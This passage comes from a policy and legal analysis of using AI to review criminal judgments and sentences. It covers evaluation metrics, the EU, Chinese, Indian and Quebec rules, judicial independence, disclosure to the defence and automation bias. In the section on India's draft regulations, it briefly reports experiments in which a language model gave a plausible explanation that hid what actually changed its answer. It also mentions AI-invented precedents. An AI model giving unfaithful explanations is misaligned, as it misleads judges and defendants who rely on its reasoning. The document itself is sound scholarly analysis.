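The lawyers may find that someone is in prison because of a wrong judgment. Keeping that secret until the test ends would be hard to defend, and it could cause prosecutors or the defendant to miss the ten-day limit for a protest or appeal. The team should agree in advance to report any serious error as soon as the lawyers confirm it. The test would then affect a few cases, but only after people had checked them, and the team could still count the original flags. The lawyers could read judgments every few days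 to reduce the risk of missing a deadline.

### Separate results for different cases

An average can hide poor results for rare offences. Suppose 160 of the 200 wrong judgments concern common offences and 40 concern rare ones. If the system finds 152 of the first group and 28 of the second, its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses 30% of the wrong judgments on rare offences.

Some types of case are normally much more common than others. Chinese courts concluded about 232,000 first-instance cases of dangerous driving in 2025, compared with 19,000 of drug trafficking and related offences. Shan (2026) reports that minor crimes accounted for 85.2% of the people whose cases prosecutors concluded that year. A system that did well on dangerous driving cases could get a high average score while failing on the cases with the longest sentences.

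Precision depends on the base rate of wrong judgments, so it can differ between courts even when the system works equally well in both. If 4% of judgments in one court and 1% in another are wrong, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will have a precision of 27% in the first court and 8% in the second. The team should therefore compare courts by sensitivity and specificity, and use precision to plan how many people each court needs to read the flags.

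False flag rates can also differ between groups of defendants, such as women and men, people from different ethnic groups, or people with and without a lawyer. If the system flags 5% of correct judgments for defendants with a lawyer and 15% for those without, correct judgments in the second group are three times as likely to be reviewed unnecessarily. Judgments often leave out the information needed to compare these groups, so the team may have to get it from the case files.

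The team should also separate flags that call for a harsher result from those that call for a milder one. In 2025, protests by Chinese prosecutors led to acquittals for 79 people who had been convicted and convictions for 51 who had been acquitted. The prosecutors' work report does not give the number of other successful protests that led to heavier or lighter sentences.

Suppose 100 of the 200 wrong sentences are too light and 100 are too heavy, and the system finds 96 of the first group and 84 of the second. Its sensitivity is again 90%, but it misses four people who were punished too lightly and 16 who were punished too severely. The 980 false flags should be divided in the same way. If 800 of them mark a sentence as too light, prosecutors who trust the system too much could challenge 800 correct sentences.

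## Checking what the law allows

Even a system that does well in a silent trial may be illegal to use, or legal only under conditions the court cannot meet. To help find out, the table gives short answers to four questions for the European Union, China, India and Quebec: may AI check a draft, may it assess the reasoning or the evidence, may it review an issued judgment, and who is responsible for the result? In the EU, "high-risk" systems are legal but come with extra duties.

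| | European Union | China | India | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | AI Act of 2024, amended in 2026 | Supreme People's Court's opinions of 2022 | Draft regulations of June 2026 | Courts' joint guidelines of 2026 |
| Does it bind? | Yes, but the main duties start in December 2027 | It directs the courts but is not legislation | Not as a draft | It advises judges |
| May AI check a draft? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with written approval | Yes, to revise text the judge has written |
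| May it assess reasoning or evidence? | Yes, usually as a high-risk system | Yes, for reference only | With approval, but it may not score witnesses' credibility | Not for legal reasoning |
| May it review an issued judgment? | Yes, with duties that depend on who runs the check | Yes | No specific provision | The guidelines are for judges, not for lawyers preparing an appeal |
| Who answers for the result? | The judge for the decision, the provider and the court for the system | The judge | The judge or officer who used the AI | The judge |

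### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. One high-risk purpose is helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law "to a concrete set of facts". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat these as alternatives, so a system that helps with either is high-risk, even if it never recommends a decision. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

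A provider, usually the company that develops the system, cannot avoid the high-risk label just by adding human review, even if a judge must approve every output. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

A system on the high-risk list can be exempt from most of the duties if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has finished, detects patterns in past decisions or departures from those patterns, or prepares material for a later assessment. The system must also not materially influence the outcome, and the Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly.

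A system that extracts the names of parties and witnesses so that clerks can send summonses performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting new claims by type can count as procedural or preparatory. But a system that reads the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk, and no exemption applies.

### A spelling check, a logic check and a deviation alert

A spelling check is the easiest to classify. The Commission doubts that a tool for proofreading judgments or improving their style is on the high-risk list. If it is, the exemption for improving finished work applies.

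How the law classifies a logic check depends on what it shows the judge. The European Commission would exempt, as quality assurance, systems that "flag errors or contradictions in finalized human work". It would also exempt a system that compares a finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft has not addressed, as long as the system does not assess credibility or suggest how the judge should answer those questions.

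Suppose a judge's draft in the taxi driver's case leaves out the punch at the hospital. A system that only reports the omission would probably be exempt. If it adds that the punch was obstruction of official duties and requires a second conviction, it is applying the law to the facts and proposing a different result. The Commission points out that the exemption covers systems that "improve" finished work, and that the legislature deliberately avoided the word "review".

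A system that reports only that the judgment contains an error, as models do in AR-Bench's first task, is harder to classify. It proposes no correction, but it has to apply the law to the facts to find the missing crime. The Commission's quality-assurance example supports an exemption, but its rule that an improvement should not change anyone's legal position counts against one, because a second conviction would change the defendant's. A provider that relied on the exemption would therefore be taking a risk.

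Deviation alerts have their own exemption, which covers systems that detect "deviations from prior decision-making patterns". The system may compare a person's assessment with earlier decisions only after the person has finished it. It may not work out criteria from those decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. It should explain any difference it finds, and someone must properly review the case, including the material behind the original decision.

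In the invented fraud case, the software predicted 36 months from past judgments and the judge imposed 54. A predicted sentence looks very much like a new assessment based on criteria from earlier decisions, so an alert based on it would probably be high-risk. A report produced after judgment, showing that 54 months is longer than most sentences in a list of similar cases, has a better chance of exemption. The Commission's example of an exempt system analyses officials' past decisions on eligibility without proposing outcomes in live cases, so an alert about a judgment not yet issued is less likely to be exempt.

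| Check | What the judge or reviewer sees | Likely class under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | A corrected name or a clearer sentence | Exempt, or not on the list |
| Contradiction | The reasons give 24 months and the order gives 30 | Exempt |
| Missing fact | The draft does not discuss the punch | Exempt |
| Legal conclusion | The punch was a second crime | High-risk |
| Comparison after judgment | The sentence is longer than most in a list of similar cases | Possibly exempt |
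| Predicted sentence | The expected sentence is 36 months | Probably high-risk |

No exemption applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour, reliability or health. Estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending from his record would be profiling, but sorting cases by the defendant's age might not be.

Judges can be profiled too. The Commission describes a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters who made them, and concludes that it cannot be exempt. A system that looks for judges with unusual sentencing habits would not be exempt either. France goes further and bans the profiling of individual judges.

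A provider also cannot make a system exempt by dividing it into harmless parts. If a product combines a spelling check, a search for similar cases and suggested text for the decision, the Commission would classify the product as a whole. A court that wants to keep its simple checks exempt should therefore run them separately from the tool that assesses legal reasoning.

### Who runs the check in the EU

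The same software can have a different status in a prosecutor's office. The Commission generally applies the Act's separate list for law enforcement to prosecutors. That list includes AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence or predicts reoffending, but not AI that looks for legal errors in an issued judgment. A prosecutor's system for reviewing judgments may therefore be high-risk only if the office also counts as a judicial authority.

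That depends partly on the office's independence. The Commission suggests looking at cases on European arrest warrants. In those cases, the Court of Justice found that prosecutors in Lübeck and Zwickau in Germany were not independent enough to issue the warrants, because the executive could influence their decisions. Oddly, a less independent office might have fewer duties when it uses AI to look for judgments to challenge.

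The judicial list does not cover lawyers for the parties, so a defence lawyer can ask a language model to find errors in a judgment without making the system high-risk under that list. The list may cover a court-appointed expert, because the expert may be acting on the court's behalf.

If a judge in an EU country checked drafts with a general-purpose chatbot, as Sir Colin Birss does in England, the chatbot's intended purpose would still be the one its provider had defined. But under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court could take on those duties if it built a chatbot into a standing tool for reviewing legal reasoning.

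The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, requires the original provider in such cases to share the necessary technical documentation, give access for testing and explain known limitations. The provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a court should read the terms before it starts building.

### Duties and dates in the EU

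Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject it and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, although the law cannot guarantee that they will notice the system's mistakes.

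The system must also record its operation automatically. The court normally has to keep those logs for at least six months, a short time for post-judgment review. The three Chinese defendants acquitted in September 2025 had been convicted more than twenty years earlier. A court would do better to keep the record of every check, whether or not it raised a flag, for as long as someone could reopen the case.

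Before a court first uses a high-risk system, it must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that the assessment must describe how the court will use the system, how often and for how long, and that the court must update it if circumstances change. Article 27 also requires the court to identify the people the system may affect, the harm they could suffer and what the court will do if harm occurs. The number of sentences a reviewing model wrongly flags as too light would be one of the most useful figures to include.

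A provider that claims an exemption must still document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can examine that assessment and fine a provider that has misclassified a system to get around the rules.

The European Union has postponed the high-risk duties for AI systems used in courts from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervision and certification were late. Systems already in service on the new date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

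A court that starts using a reviewing system in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years without these duties. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change and end that period early. Waiting to meet the duties would still be unwise, because a wrong flag can harm a defendant just as much before the deadline.

Some provisions apply already. Courts that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. To test for bias by comparing false flags between ethnic groups, a team needs data on ethnicity, which EU law specially protects. The 2026 amendment lets the team use such data where it is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. The team must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the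 bias.

### China's opinions of 2022

The Supreme People's Court's opinions on AI in the courts, issued in December 2022, support tools that help judges examine evidence, review legal documents and find similar cases. They also support deviation alerts as part of court management. AI may therefore comment on a draft, the evidence or an issued judgment.

The main restriction is that AI's results may serve only as a reference for deciding cases or supervising trials. AI may not replace the judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and whoever decides the case remains responsible. Users also have the right to decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

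That right is hard to reconcile with Shanghai's forced alerts, feedback deadlines and possible investigations of judges who ignore a warning. The court could reply that judges only have to respond to a warning and remain free to reject it. But if only rejecting a warning is risky, judges have a reason to treat it as more than a reference.

The opinions are a policy document, not a statute or a formal judicial interpretation that courts must apply as law. Lower courts have strong reasons to follow them, but a defendant probably could not overturn a judgment just by showing that the court breached them. They also address courts, not prosecutors. A prosecutor who uses AI to look for judgments to protest still needs a "definite error" under the Criminal Procedure Law.

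### India's draft regulations

India is considering much more detailed rules. The Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 20 June. The rules would cover tribunals as well as courts. Each High Court's chief justice would choose when they take effect in the courts below, so the rules could start at different times in different parts of the country.

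The draft lists citation verification among the permitted uses, although it does not expressly mention checking judgments. A court could therefore run the simple lookup that could have exposed the fake precedents in the land dispute and the insolvency case. The court would need written approval first, and a nominated officer would have to supervise the system and verify its results.

Checking a judgment for contradictions before it is issued is not on the list, which is only illustrative, so this use would need separate written approval. The authority deciding whether to approve it must record its reasons, and under the draft, courts are to presume in favour of responsible adoption. A well-tested logic check would therefore have a reasonable chance of approval.

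Deviation alerts would be harder to permit under the draft. It bars AI from "dispute-outcome prediction", which appears to include predicting a sentence from similar cases. It also prohibits continuous monitoring of judges unless another law authorises it, and this could rule out a system that tracks each judge's sentences over time. AI may assist with sentencing, but its output is advisory and the judge must evaluate the question independently.

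The draft prohibits using risk scores to determine the credibility of parties or witnesses. Software could still find conflicting statements if the court approved that use.

Another prohibition might rule out using language models to review criminal judgments at all. No court may use an "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system where it may materially affect someone's rights or liberty. The Supreme Court of India defines an explainable system as one that can give an understandable account of the reasoning, factors and process behind its output. The experiments with hints showed that a language model can give a clear explanation that leaves out what changed its answer.

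It would be hard for today's language models to meet the definition if Indian courts read it strictly. If the courts accept any plausible explanation, the prohibition will protect very little. Another part of the draft only restricts opaque systems and requires closer scrutiny of them, so the final version should make clear which rule applies.

The draft is clearer about responsibility, which it places "exclusively" on the officer who makes the decision. The officer cannot use hallucination or the system's opacity to excuse a plainly wrong decision. The trial judge in Andhra Pradesh, who believed the four invented cases were real, would still be responsible for relying on them. But the draft also lets the officer skip verification by recording reasons in writing. A person can check citations in minutes, so it is hard to see what would be a good reason for not checking them.

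Two of the draft's rules on testing also need attention. The first provides for trials in an isolated environment, much like silent trials, and forbids using their results in any actual decision. If lawyers confirmed during such a trial that someone was in prison because of a wrong judgment, it is unclear whether they could report it. The second requires audits to be in-house and bars sharing datasets or source code with outsiders for audits elsewhere. Independent lawyers could still examine a system's flags on court premises if the court invited them, but the court does not have to invite them.

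For judgments already issued, the draft binds courts but not prosecutors. It also affects lawyers who appeal. A lawyer who uses AI to prepare appeal documents would have to declare this to the court, which could then ask which system the lawyer used and how they verified the result.

### Logical gaps under Quebec's guidelines

Under joint guidelines that Quebec's courts issued in September 2026, judges may use generative AI to revise text they have written, but not for legal reasoning. A check for logical gaps falls partly into both categories, because the judge has already written the text but the AI has to follow the argument to find what is missing.

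Suppose a draft judgment contradicts itself about whether a witness told the truth. If a tool points out the two passages and leaves the judge to decide which is wrong, that seems close enough to revision. But if it adds that the claim must therefore fail, it has supplied legal reasoning.

There is a good argument for reading the guidelines more strictly. A tool that chooses which gaps to report can steer the judge's attention, and one that reports none may reassure a judge whose argument is weak. A judge who wants to stay clearly within the guidelines could ask only about names, dates, figures and unclear sentences, then reread the reasoning without AI. But this would leave out the AI check of the reasoning, which is the most valuable part. The courts could settle the question by adding to the guidelines an example of a permitted question about a logical gap.

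### Advice from the Council of Europe and UNESCO

The Council of Europe is more sceptical of deviation alerts than China's Supreme People's Court. In its 2018 ethical charter, the Council's CEPEJ commission urges extreme caution about tying a judge's choice to the mass of other judges' decisions, because a large number of decisions cannot replace the law. The charter would also let parties object to AI processing of their case and have a court hear it directly. Both the charter and UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals are advisory. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that can bind the states that ratify it, but its duties are general and it has no detailed rules for checking judgments.

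## Deciding who sees a flag and who may answer it

A court that uses AI to check judgments and sentences has to choose who receives each flag. The same flag can lead to a corrected paragraph, a question from the court president or a longer prison term, depending on who gets it and when.

| Recipient | What it makes possible | What it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | Correcting a draft at once, without pressure from above | The parties cannot object to a bad suggestion, and nobody notices if the judge ignores a good one |
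| The judge's superiors | Seeing patterns across many cases and making sure that someone answers the flag | The judge's independence |
| Prosecutors | A protest, including one against a sentence that is too light | The balance between the two sides, especially if prosecutors keep flags that favour the defence to themselves |
| An appeal court | Correcting an error that neither side raised | The court's neutrality, if it searches for points that help one side |
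| The parties | An answer from the people who know the case best | Speed and finality, because the losing side has a reason to pursue every flag |
| The public | Outside scrutiny of the courts and of the system | The privacy of people in the case, and the reputation of judges whose judgments were correct |

In a draft check, the judge should normally see the flag first and alone, because only the judge can change the text. But if a flag raises a point that neither side has argued and that could change the result, the judge should put the point to both sides before relying on it.

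Sending flags directly to an appeal court is better suited to China, where appeal courts must review the whole case anyway, than to countries where they mainly decide the points the parties raise. An appeal court could protect its neutrality by sending AI flags to the parties as well as the judges, as the Criminal Appeal Office in London does with unlawful sentences.

Publishing individual flags is harder to justify. At the 15.5% precision in the earlier example, more than five out of six published flags would wrongly indicate that a judge had made a mistake. A court could instead publish totals, such as how many flags people confirmed, and let outsiders run their own checks on published judgments.

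Chinese courts have made such outside checks harder. Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* describes a sharp fall in the number of judgments available online, and a leaked instruction to courts to upload all their judgments to an internal database. With such a database, judges' superiors can see more of their work. *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* (Fan, 2024), a study of how Chinese courts manage their judges, links the restrictions on publication to a renewed emphasis on supervision inside the courts.

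### Explaining a departure to court leaders

In an article for the University of Cologne, Jiajun Luo, a legal scholar at New York University, reports that Chinese systems warn judges when a draft departs from earlier rulings or internal guidelines. The judge must then justify the departure to the court's leaders before proceeding. Luo argues that this creates a "presumption against independent reasoning".

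The presumption can affect sentences even if the leaders never refuse. Suppose a judge hesitates between 36 months, the usual sentence, and 28 months, which seems slightly fairer. With 36, the judgment can go out today, but choosing 28 means writing a justification, waiting for a reply and perhaps getting a reputation for being difficult. When the arguments are finely balanced, those drawbacks may be enough to make the judge choose 36.

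Luo also finds that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. Judges at one court in Jiangsu used the phrase "multiple-choice justice" to describe a platform that drafts whole judgments.

These findings come from fieldwork and documents, but Luo does not say how many judges took part, which courts they worked in or how often leaders rejected a departure. No fuller study of these alerts seems to be public. The article is good evidence that the practice exists, but not of how common it is or how many sentences it changes.

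Fan interviewed court presidents, division heads and managers between October 2023 and July 2024, and describes what the leaders can do. Since 2023, court leaders have again had to approve certain drafts before the court can issue them. A leader who disagrees can ask the judges to reconsider, or send the case to the court's judicial committee, whose decision binds the judges.

One manager told Fan that young judges already knew the law, so this approval was mainly meant to teach them to consider the political and social effects of their judgments. If a leader with this aim receives a deviation alert, the judge may have to answer for something other than a legal error.

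A serious argument for limiting judges' discretion is that courts should treat similar cases alike. China's Supreme People's Court requires judges to search for similar cases before deciding, according to China Justice Observer. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* says the official definition of similarity covers the basic facts, the points in dispute and the legal questions. Luo objects that, in practice, authorities inside the court often decide which cases count as similar.

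Equal treatment is a good reason to make judges explain an unusual sentence, but not to make them explain it privately to their superiors. If the judge explains the sentence in the judgment, the defendant, the prosecutors and the appeal court can read the reasons and challenge them. A defendant who never sees a memo to the court president can't challenge what it says. Fan takes a similar approach to cases that might set a new standard, recommending that the system give judges information about comparable cases and that courts limit their leaders' power to approve the drafts.

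Shanghai's official position is that the judge stays in charge, which Jia bases on the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that China's top judge, Zhang Jun, also warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise fairness.

Luo's criticism, however, is more about superiors using machines to control judges than about machines replacing judges. Under a rule that only the judge may decide, a court leader could still use a flag to put pressure on the judge. Jia wants the system to send risk factors to court leaders so that they can review drafts more precisely.

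### Croatia's registrations judge

Croatia's appeal courts had a human version of the deviation alert. Before a panel's decision went to the parties, a "registrations judge" appointed by the court's president compared it with earlier decisions (de Werd, 2024). If it was inconsistent with them, the registrations judge could hold it back and ask the panel to change it. If the panel refused, a meeting of judges from the same section of the court could adopt a legal position that the panel had to follow.

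The EU's highest court ruled against this system in July 2024, after a registrations judge refused to register decisions in three insolvency appeals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Only the judicial panel responsible for a case can decide its outcome* (2024), EU law forbids both the registrations judge's veto and the binding instruction from the section meeting, because only the judges responsible for a case may decide it. The parties did not know that the registrations judge was involved and could not put their arguments to the meeting.

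The answer was not obvious. Bačić Selanec and Petrić point out in *New Frontiers for Article 19(1) TEU* that the judges went against the opinion of their Advocate General, who advises the Court before it decides.

An EU court would probably face the same objection if its president could hold back a judgment until the judge had dealt with an AI flag. Using software to find the inconsistency would not remove the objection, because the Court objected to someone outside the panel controlling the decision. A warning that the panel can reject on its own is much safer.

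EU law allows a judge outside the panel to refer a case to a larger panel for consistency, but only if the referral happens before the first panel deliberates, legislation clearly sets out when referral is possible, and the parties can take part in the new proceedings. A flag on a finished draft comes too late. A system that read the case file before the hearing and found that the court's earlier decisions conflicted could flag the conflict in time.

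### France's ban on comparing judges

Outsiders could put pressure on judges too, for example by counting the flags on each judge's decisions and publishing a ranking. France has made this kind of comparison a crime. *Amendement no 1425* by Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018), which the lower house of parliament adopted in November 2018, forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court registry staff if the purpose or effect is to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, real or supposed. The penalties are up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

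The justice reform of 23 March 2019 made the ban law and set conditions for publishing judgments as open data, according to USM (2025), a union of French judges. The published judgments would normally name the judges. Terlier and colleagues wanted to prevent people from using them to claim, for example, that one judge is harsher than another or sides more often with women than with men. Hiding the names was another option, but supporters of a separate amendment in the Assemblée nationale noted that no European country did so.

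Rankings can be unfair. A judge who hears the most serious cases will look harsh, and a judge who fears a bad ranking may choose the usual sentence to avoid one, just as a judge might to avoid an alert. But the ban also makes real unfairness harder to discover. Wu's study found a few Beijing judges far from the collective pattern, and a researcher who used judges' names to repeat it would risk prosecution in France. Defendants in court for the first time will not know which local judges are harsh, though experienced lawyers will still know from practice.

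Most AI checks would not need the forbidden data. A system can find a missing charge, an invented precedent or an unlawful fine without knowing who wrote the judgment, and it can compare sentences after removing the judges' names. It could not lawfully rank judges by the number of flags or use a judge's name to predict a sentence. Results for a court with only one criminal judge could also be a problem, because they would in effect describe that judge.

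It is less clear whether the ban applies inside the courts. Terlier and colleagues explain it as a limit on the use of published judgments, so a court president may still be able to make the same comparison using internal records. If so, the people with the most power over judges' careers could compare them even though the public could not.

### Whether a flag can lead to a longer sentence

In the version of the invented fraud case where the judge overlooked the earlier conviction, the man received 36 months. A reviewing model checks the issued judgment and flags that he finished a prison term less than five years before the fraud. If this is correct, he is a repeat offender, and the proper sentence might be 48 months. He thinks 36 months is already too long and has appealed.

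If nobody else challenges the judgment, the higher court in China cannot raise the sentence above 36 months, even if the flag is correct. Without this rule, people with good grounds might be too afraid to appeal. The higher court also cannot avoid the rule by sending the case back. The first court could then increase the punishment only if there were new criminal facts and the prosecutors added them to the charges. An earlier conviction would not count, because it is not a new crime.

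A protest removes this limit. If the prosecutors file one within ten days of receiving the judgment, the higher court can impose 48 months. If the flag reaches them on the eleventh day, they have to wait until the judgment takes effect and then persuade a higher office to protest. A one-day delay in sending the flag could save the man a year in prison.

Prosecutors can also protest a sentence because they think it is too heavy, but they do not control the result. Prosecutors in Beijing recommended a suspended sentence for Yu Jinping, who killed a pedestrian while driving drunk, and protested when the court sentenced him to two years in prison. In December 2019, the higher court increased the sentence to three and a half years. So a flag that seems to help a defendant can harm him if it leads to a protest.

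### What the defence needs to see

The man in the fraud case will get a copy of any protest, including the prosecutors' reasons, and can answer them. The prosecutors might argue that this is enough, since they would not have to reveal which colleague first noticed an error.

But the flag itself may be based on a mistake. Suppose the model took September 2019 from the old judgment as the end of the man's earlier prison term, but a court later shortened the term and he finished it in March 2019. He committed the fraud in June 2024. That is four years and nine months after the date the model used, which would make him a repeat offender, but five years and three months after he actually finished the term, so he is not one.

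The man knows when he left prison, so if he can see the date the model used, he can point out the mistake immediately. If the protest only calls him a repeat offender, his lawyer first has to work out how the prosecutors reached that conclusion. He should therefore receive the facts and the legal rule behind the flag, and be told that AI raised it.

Existing rules may not require even the statement. The two California courts testing Learned Hand require disclosure only for documents written entirely with generative AI, according to CalMatters. That requirement would not cover a flag that led a person to write a protest or change a judgment. Jia wants Shanghai's courts to give parties similar cases and a forecast of the result, but does not mention showing them warnings about the judgments in their own cases.

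Companies may also want to keep their systems secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a commercial risk score even though the defendant could not examine how the company calculated it. A flag about a legal error should cause less difficulty, because the defence mainly needs the date, the article and the passages it relies on. The court can disclose these without revealing how the model works.

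To run the same check, the defence would need the same version of the model, its instructions and every document it read. The lawyer could then correct the date and run the check several times to see whether the flag disappeared.

The defence has good reason to want access to the prosecutors' AI tools, since it may be at a disadvantage without them. Research on Shanghai's prosecutors, described by the European Chinese Law Research Hub, found that judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it. Prosecutors may have used AI in easier cases, so the tool may not have caused the whole difference.

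Disclosure matters most when the flag would help the defendant. If the model flags a 36-month sentence as too long and a prosecutor decides not to act, the defendant may never find out, and his ten days to appeal will pass. Prosecutors should send such flags to the defence promptly, with a warning that many flags are false. The defence can then decide whether to pursue the flag.

### Reasons that a judge can defend

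A judge who sees a flag on a draft may also adopt its conclusion without having a reason for it. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a decision a court's decision, not merely a way to make it transparent. In the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), De Oliveira writes that a court can bind the parties only if it has a justification for the particular case "that a human judge has authored and can defend".

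On this view, a statistical system, however accurate, cannot supply the justification because it produces correlations, not reasons about the case. De Oliveira would allow AI to support a decision but not to replace it, and the test is whether reasoning written by a person still determines the legal result.

The argument has little force against post-judgment review, because the judge has already given reasons and a flag does not change them. If someone challenges the judgment, the higher court has to examine the error and give its own reasons for any new decision.

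Draft checks are more difficult, even if the judge has already chosen a sentence. Suppose a flag leads the judge in the fraud case to check the man's prison record. The judge finds that he is a repeat offender and raises the sentence to 48 months, a change the judge can defend. Now suppose the judge sees only a predicted sentence of 48 months, raises the sentence to match and adds a line about the seriousness of the fraud. The prediction caused the change, but the judge gives a different reason in the judgment. This is close to the practice Luo describes.

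De Oliveira's contrast between correlations and reasons applies better to deviation alerts than to flags that identify a fact and a legal rule. Even if the model's explanation is unreliable, a judge can check the prison record and the statute. If both support the change, the judge has a reason that does not depend on the model. Judges have long used lawyers' arguments and clerks' memos in the same way.

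The duty to give reasons also matters when the model raises no flag. If a prisoner complains that the court misread the law, and the court rejects the petition because the system found nothing wrong, the prisoner has no argument to contest. Someone still has to explain why the court read the law correctly.

### When a late flag should reopen a case

A court can run a new model on old judgments at any time, and the new model will probably flag some that the last one passed. If every plausible flag could reopen a case, no judgment would ever be final. A person who has served a sentence, a victim and the winner of a civil case all need to know at some point that the case is over.

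A flag is not new evidence if the model read only the judgment or the file. It may still point to an error that justifies a retrial, such as a misapplication of the law. Jia notes that Chinese courts also have to use a retrial or a similar procedure to correct errors in the order or in the identification of the parties.

The most important consideration should be whether reopening the case would help or harm the defendant. A court acquitted Che and two other men after more than twenty years, and finality was no reason to uphold their convictions. The state has a weaker claim to reopen a case when doing so would harm the defendant, because it chose the charges and had its own chance to challenge the judgment.

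German law gives finality particular weight in such cases. In October 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed a new trial of someone acquitted of murder if new evidence appeared. The case concerned a man acquitted in the 1980s, before DNA evidence pointed to him. If a model found that a court had misread a statute years ago, that would be a much weaker reason to retry someone than DNA evidence.

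Chinese law protects defendants less. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2021 interpretation of the Criminal Procedure Law, a retrial should generally not lead to a heavier punishment unless prosecutors have protested. If a flag on the fraud sentence reaches the court president a year later, a retrial will normally leave the man with no more than 36 months. If the flag reaches the prosecutors instead and a higher office protests, he could get 48 months.

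A fairer rule would have no time limit for errors that harmed the defendant, as long as a person confirmed the flag and the error could have affected the conviction or sentence. For errors that helped the defendant, prosecutors would normally have to act within the ordinary protest deadline. Victims could object that this would leave some offenders with sentences that are too light. That is a real drawback, and a good reason to run the check in the first few days after judgment, while everyone can still respond.

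In a civil case, correcting an error for one party usually harms the other, so the court needs a time limit that applies equally to both. In any kind of case, if a higher court has already considered and rejected a point, another flag on it should not reopen the case without new evidence or a new legal argument.

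## Organising human oversight

A person has to decide whether a flag is right before anyone acts on it, no matter who receives the flag. Automation bias can lead that person to accept it too readily. Anchoring, in which a number or opinion seen first influences a later judgment, can affect even a person who checks carefully. Studies of courts, prosecutors and doctors give some idea of how strong these effects are and what reduces them.

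### What Shanghai's acceptance rates measure

Shanghai's "206" system helps prosecutors and judges throughout a criminal case. It finds similar cases and predicts a sentence from more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, by Wu and Lin, reports data from the city's prosecutors, including the acceptance rates mentioned earlier (75.8% with AI support and 65.6% without it). It also reports that cases took 23% less time with AI support.

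Even if easier cases do not explain the difference, a higher acceptance rate does not show that the recommendations were more often correct. The system learned from past verdicts, so it predicts what judges usually do, and judges will tend to agree with it. They may also have seen the same prediction. Under China's Criminal Procedure Law, courts should generally adopt the prosecutors' recommendation when the defendant pleads guilty, as happens in the great majority of cases.

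Suppose a man should get 24 months for fraud, but the system predicts 36 because it misses that he repaid his victims. According to Wu and Lin, prosecutors may show defendants such predictions when negotiating a plea. The man sees the figure and agrees to plead guilty, the prosecutor recommends 36 months, and the judge accepts. The case adds one more accepted recommendation to the statistics, even though the man will spend an extra year in prison.

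Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first struggled greatly to depart from it, even when the case justified a different sentence. This finding comes from fieldwork, so it does not measure how many months the system's prediction shifts a prosecutor's typical recommendation. They also warn that when a sentence is wrong, the prosecutor can blame the software and the developer can blame the prosecutor.

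### Judges with and without risk scores

An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured agreement and accuracy separately. At a first hearing there, the judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise or require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these hearings. In about half, chosen at random, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime.

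The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the hearings where the judge saw it and in 69.9% of those where the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised the match rate by less than six percentage points, so the 75.5% rate is not evidence of heavy reliance. Seeing it also did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

Accuracy was hard to measure because nobody can know whether a person who had to pay bail would have offended without it. But hearings were randomly assigned to receive the recommendation or not, so both groups should have contained similar shares of people who would offend if released. The judge required bail about equally often in both groups, at just over 25%. If the recommendation had helped the judge choose the right people to require bail from, fewer of those released on a promise should have missed court or committed crimes. The researchers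 found no significant difference. A court could test flags similarly by showing reviewers the flags on a random half of the judgments and having independent lawyers assess the results.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this experiment and other, mostly American, research on risk scores. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, that judges often override them, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In one analysis they cite, which combined 22 studies, the odds of imprisonment were 37% lower with risk assessment. That would be a substantial reduction, for example from 50% of defendants imprisoned to about 39%, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

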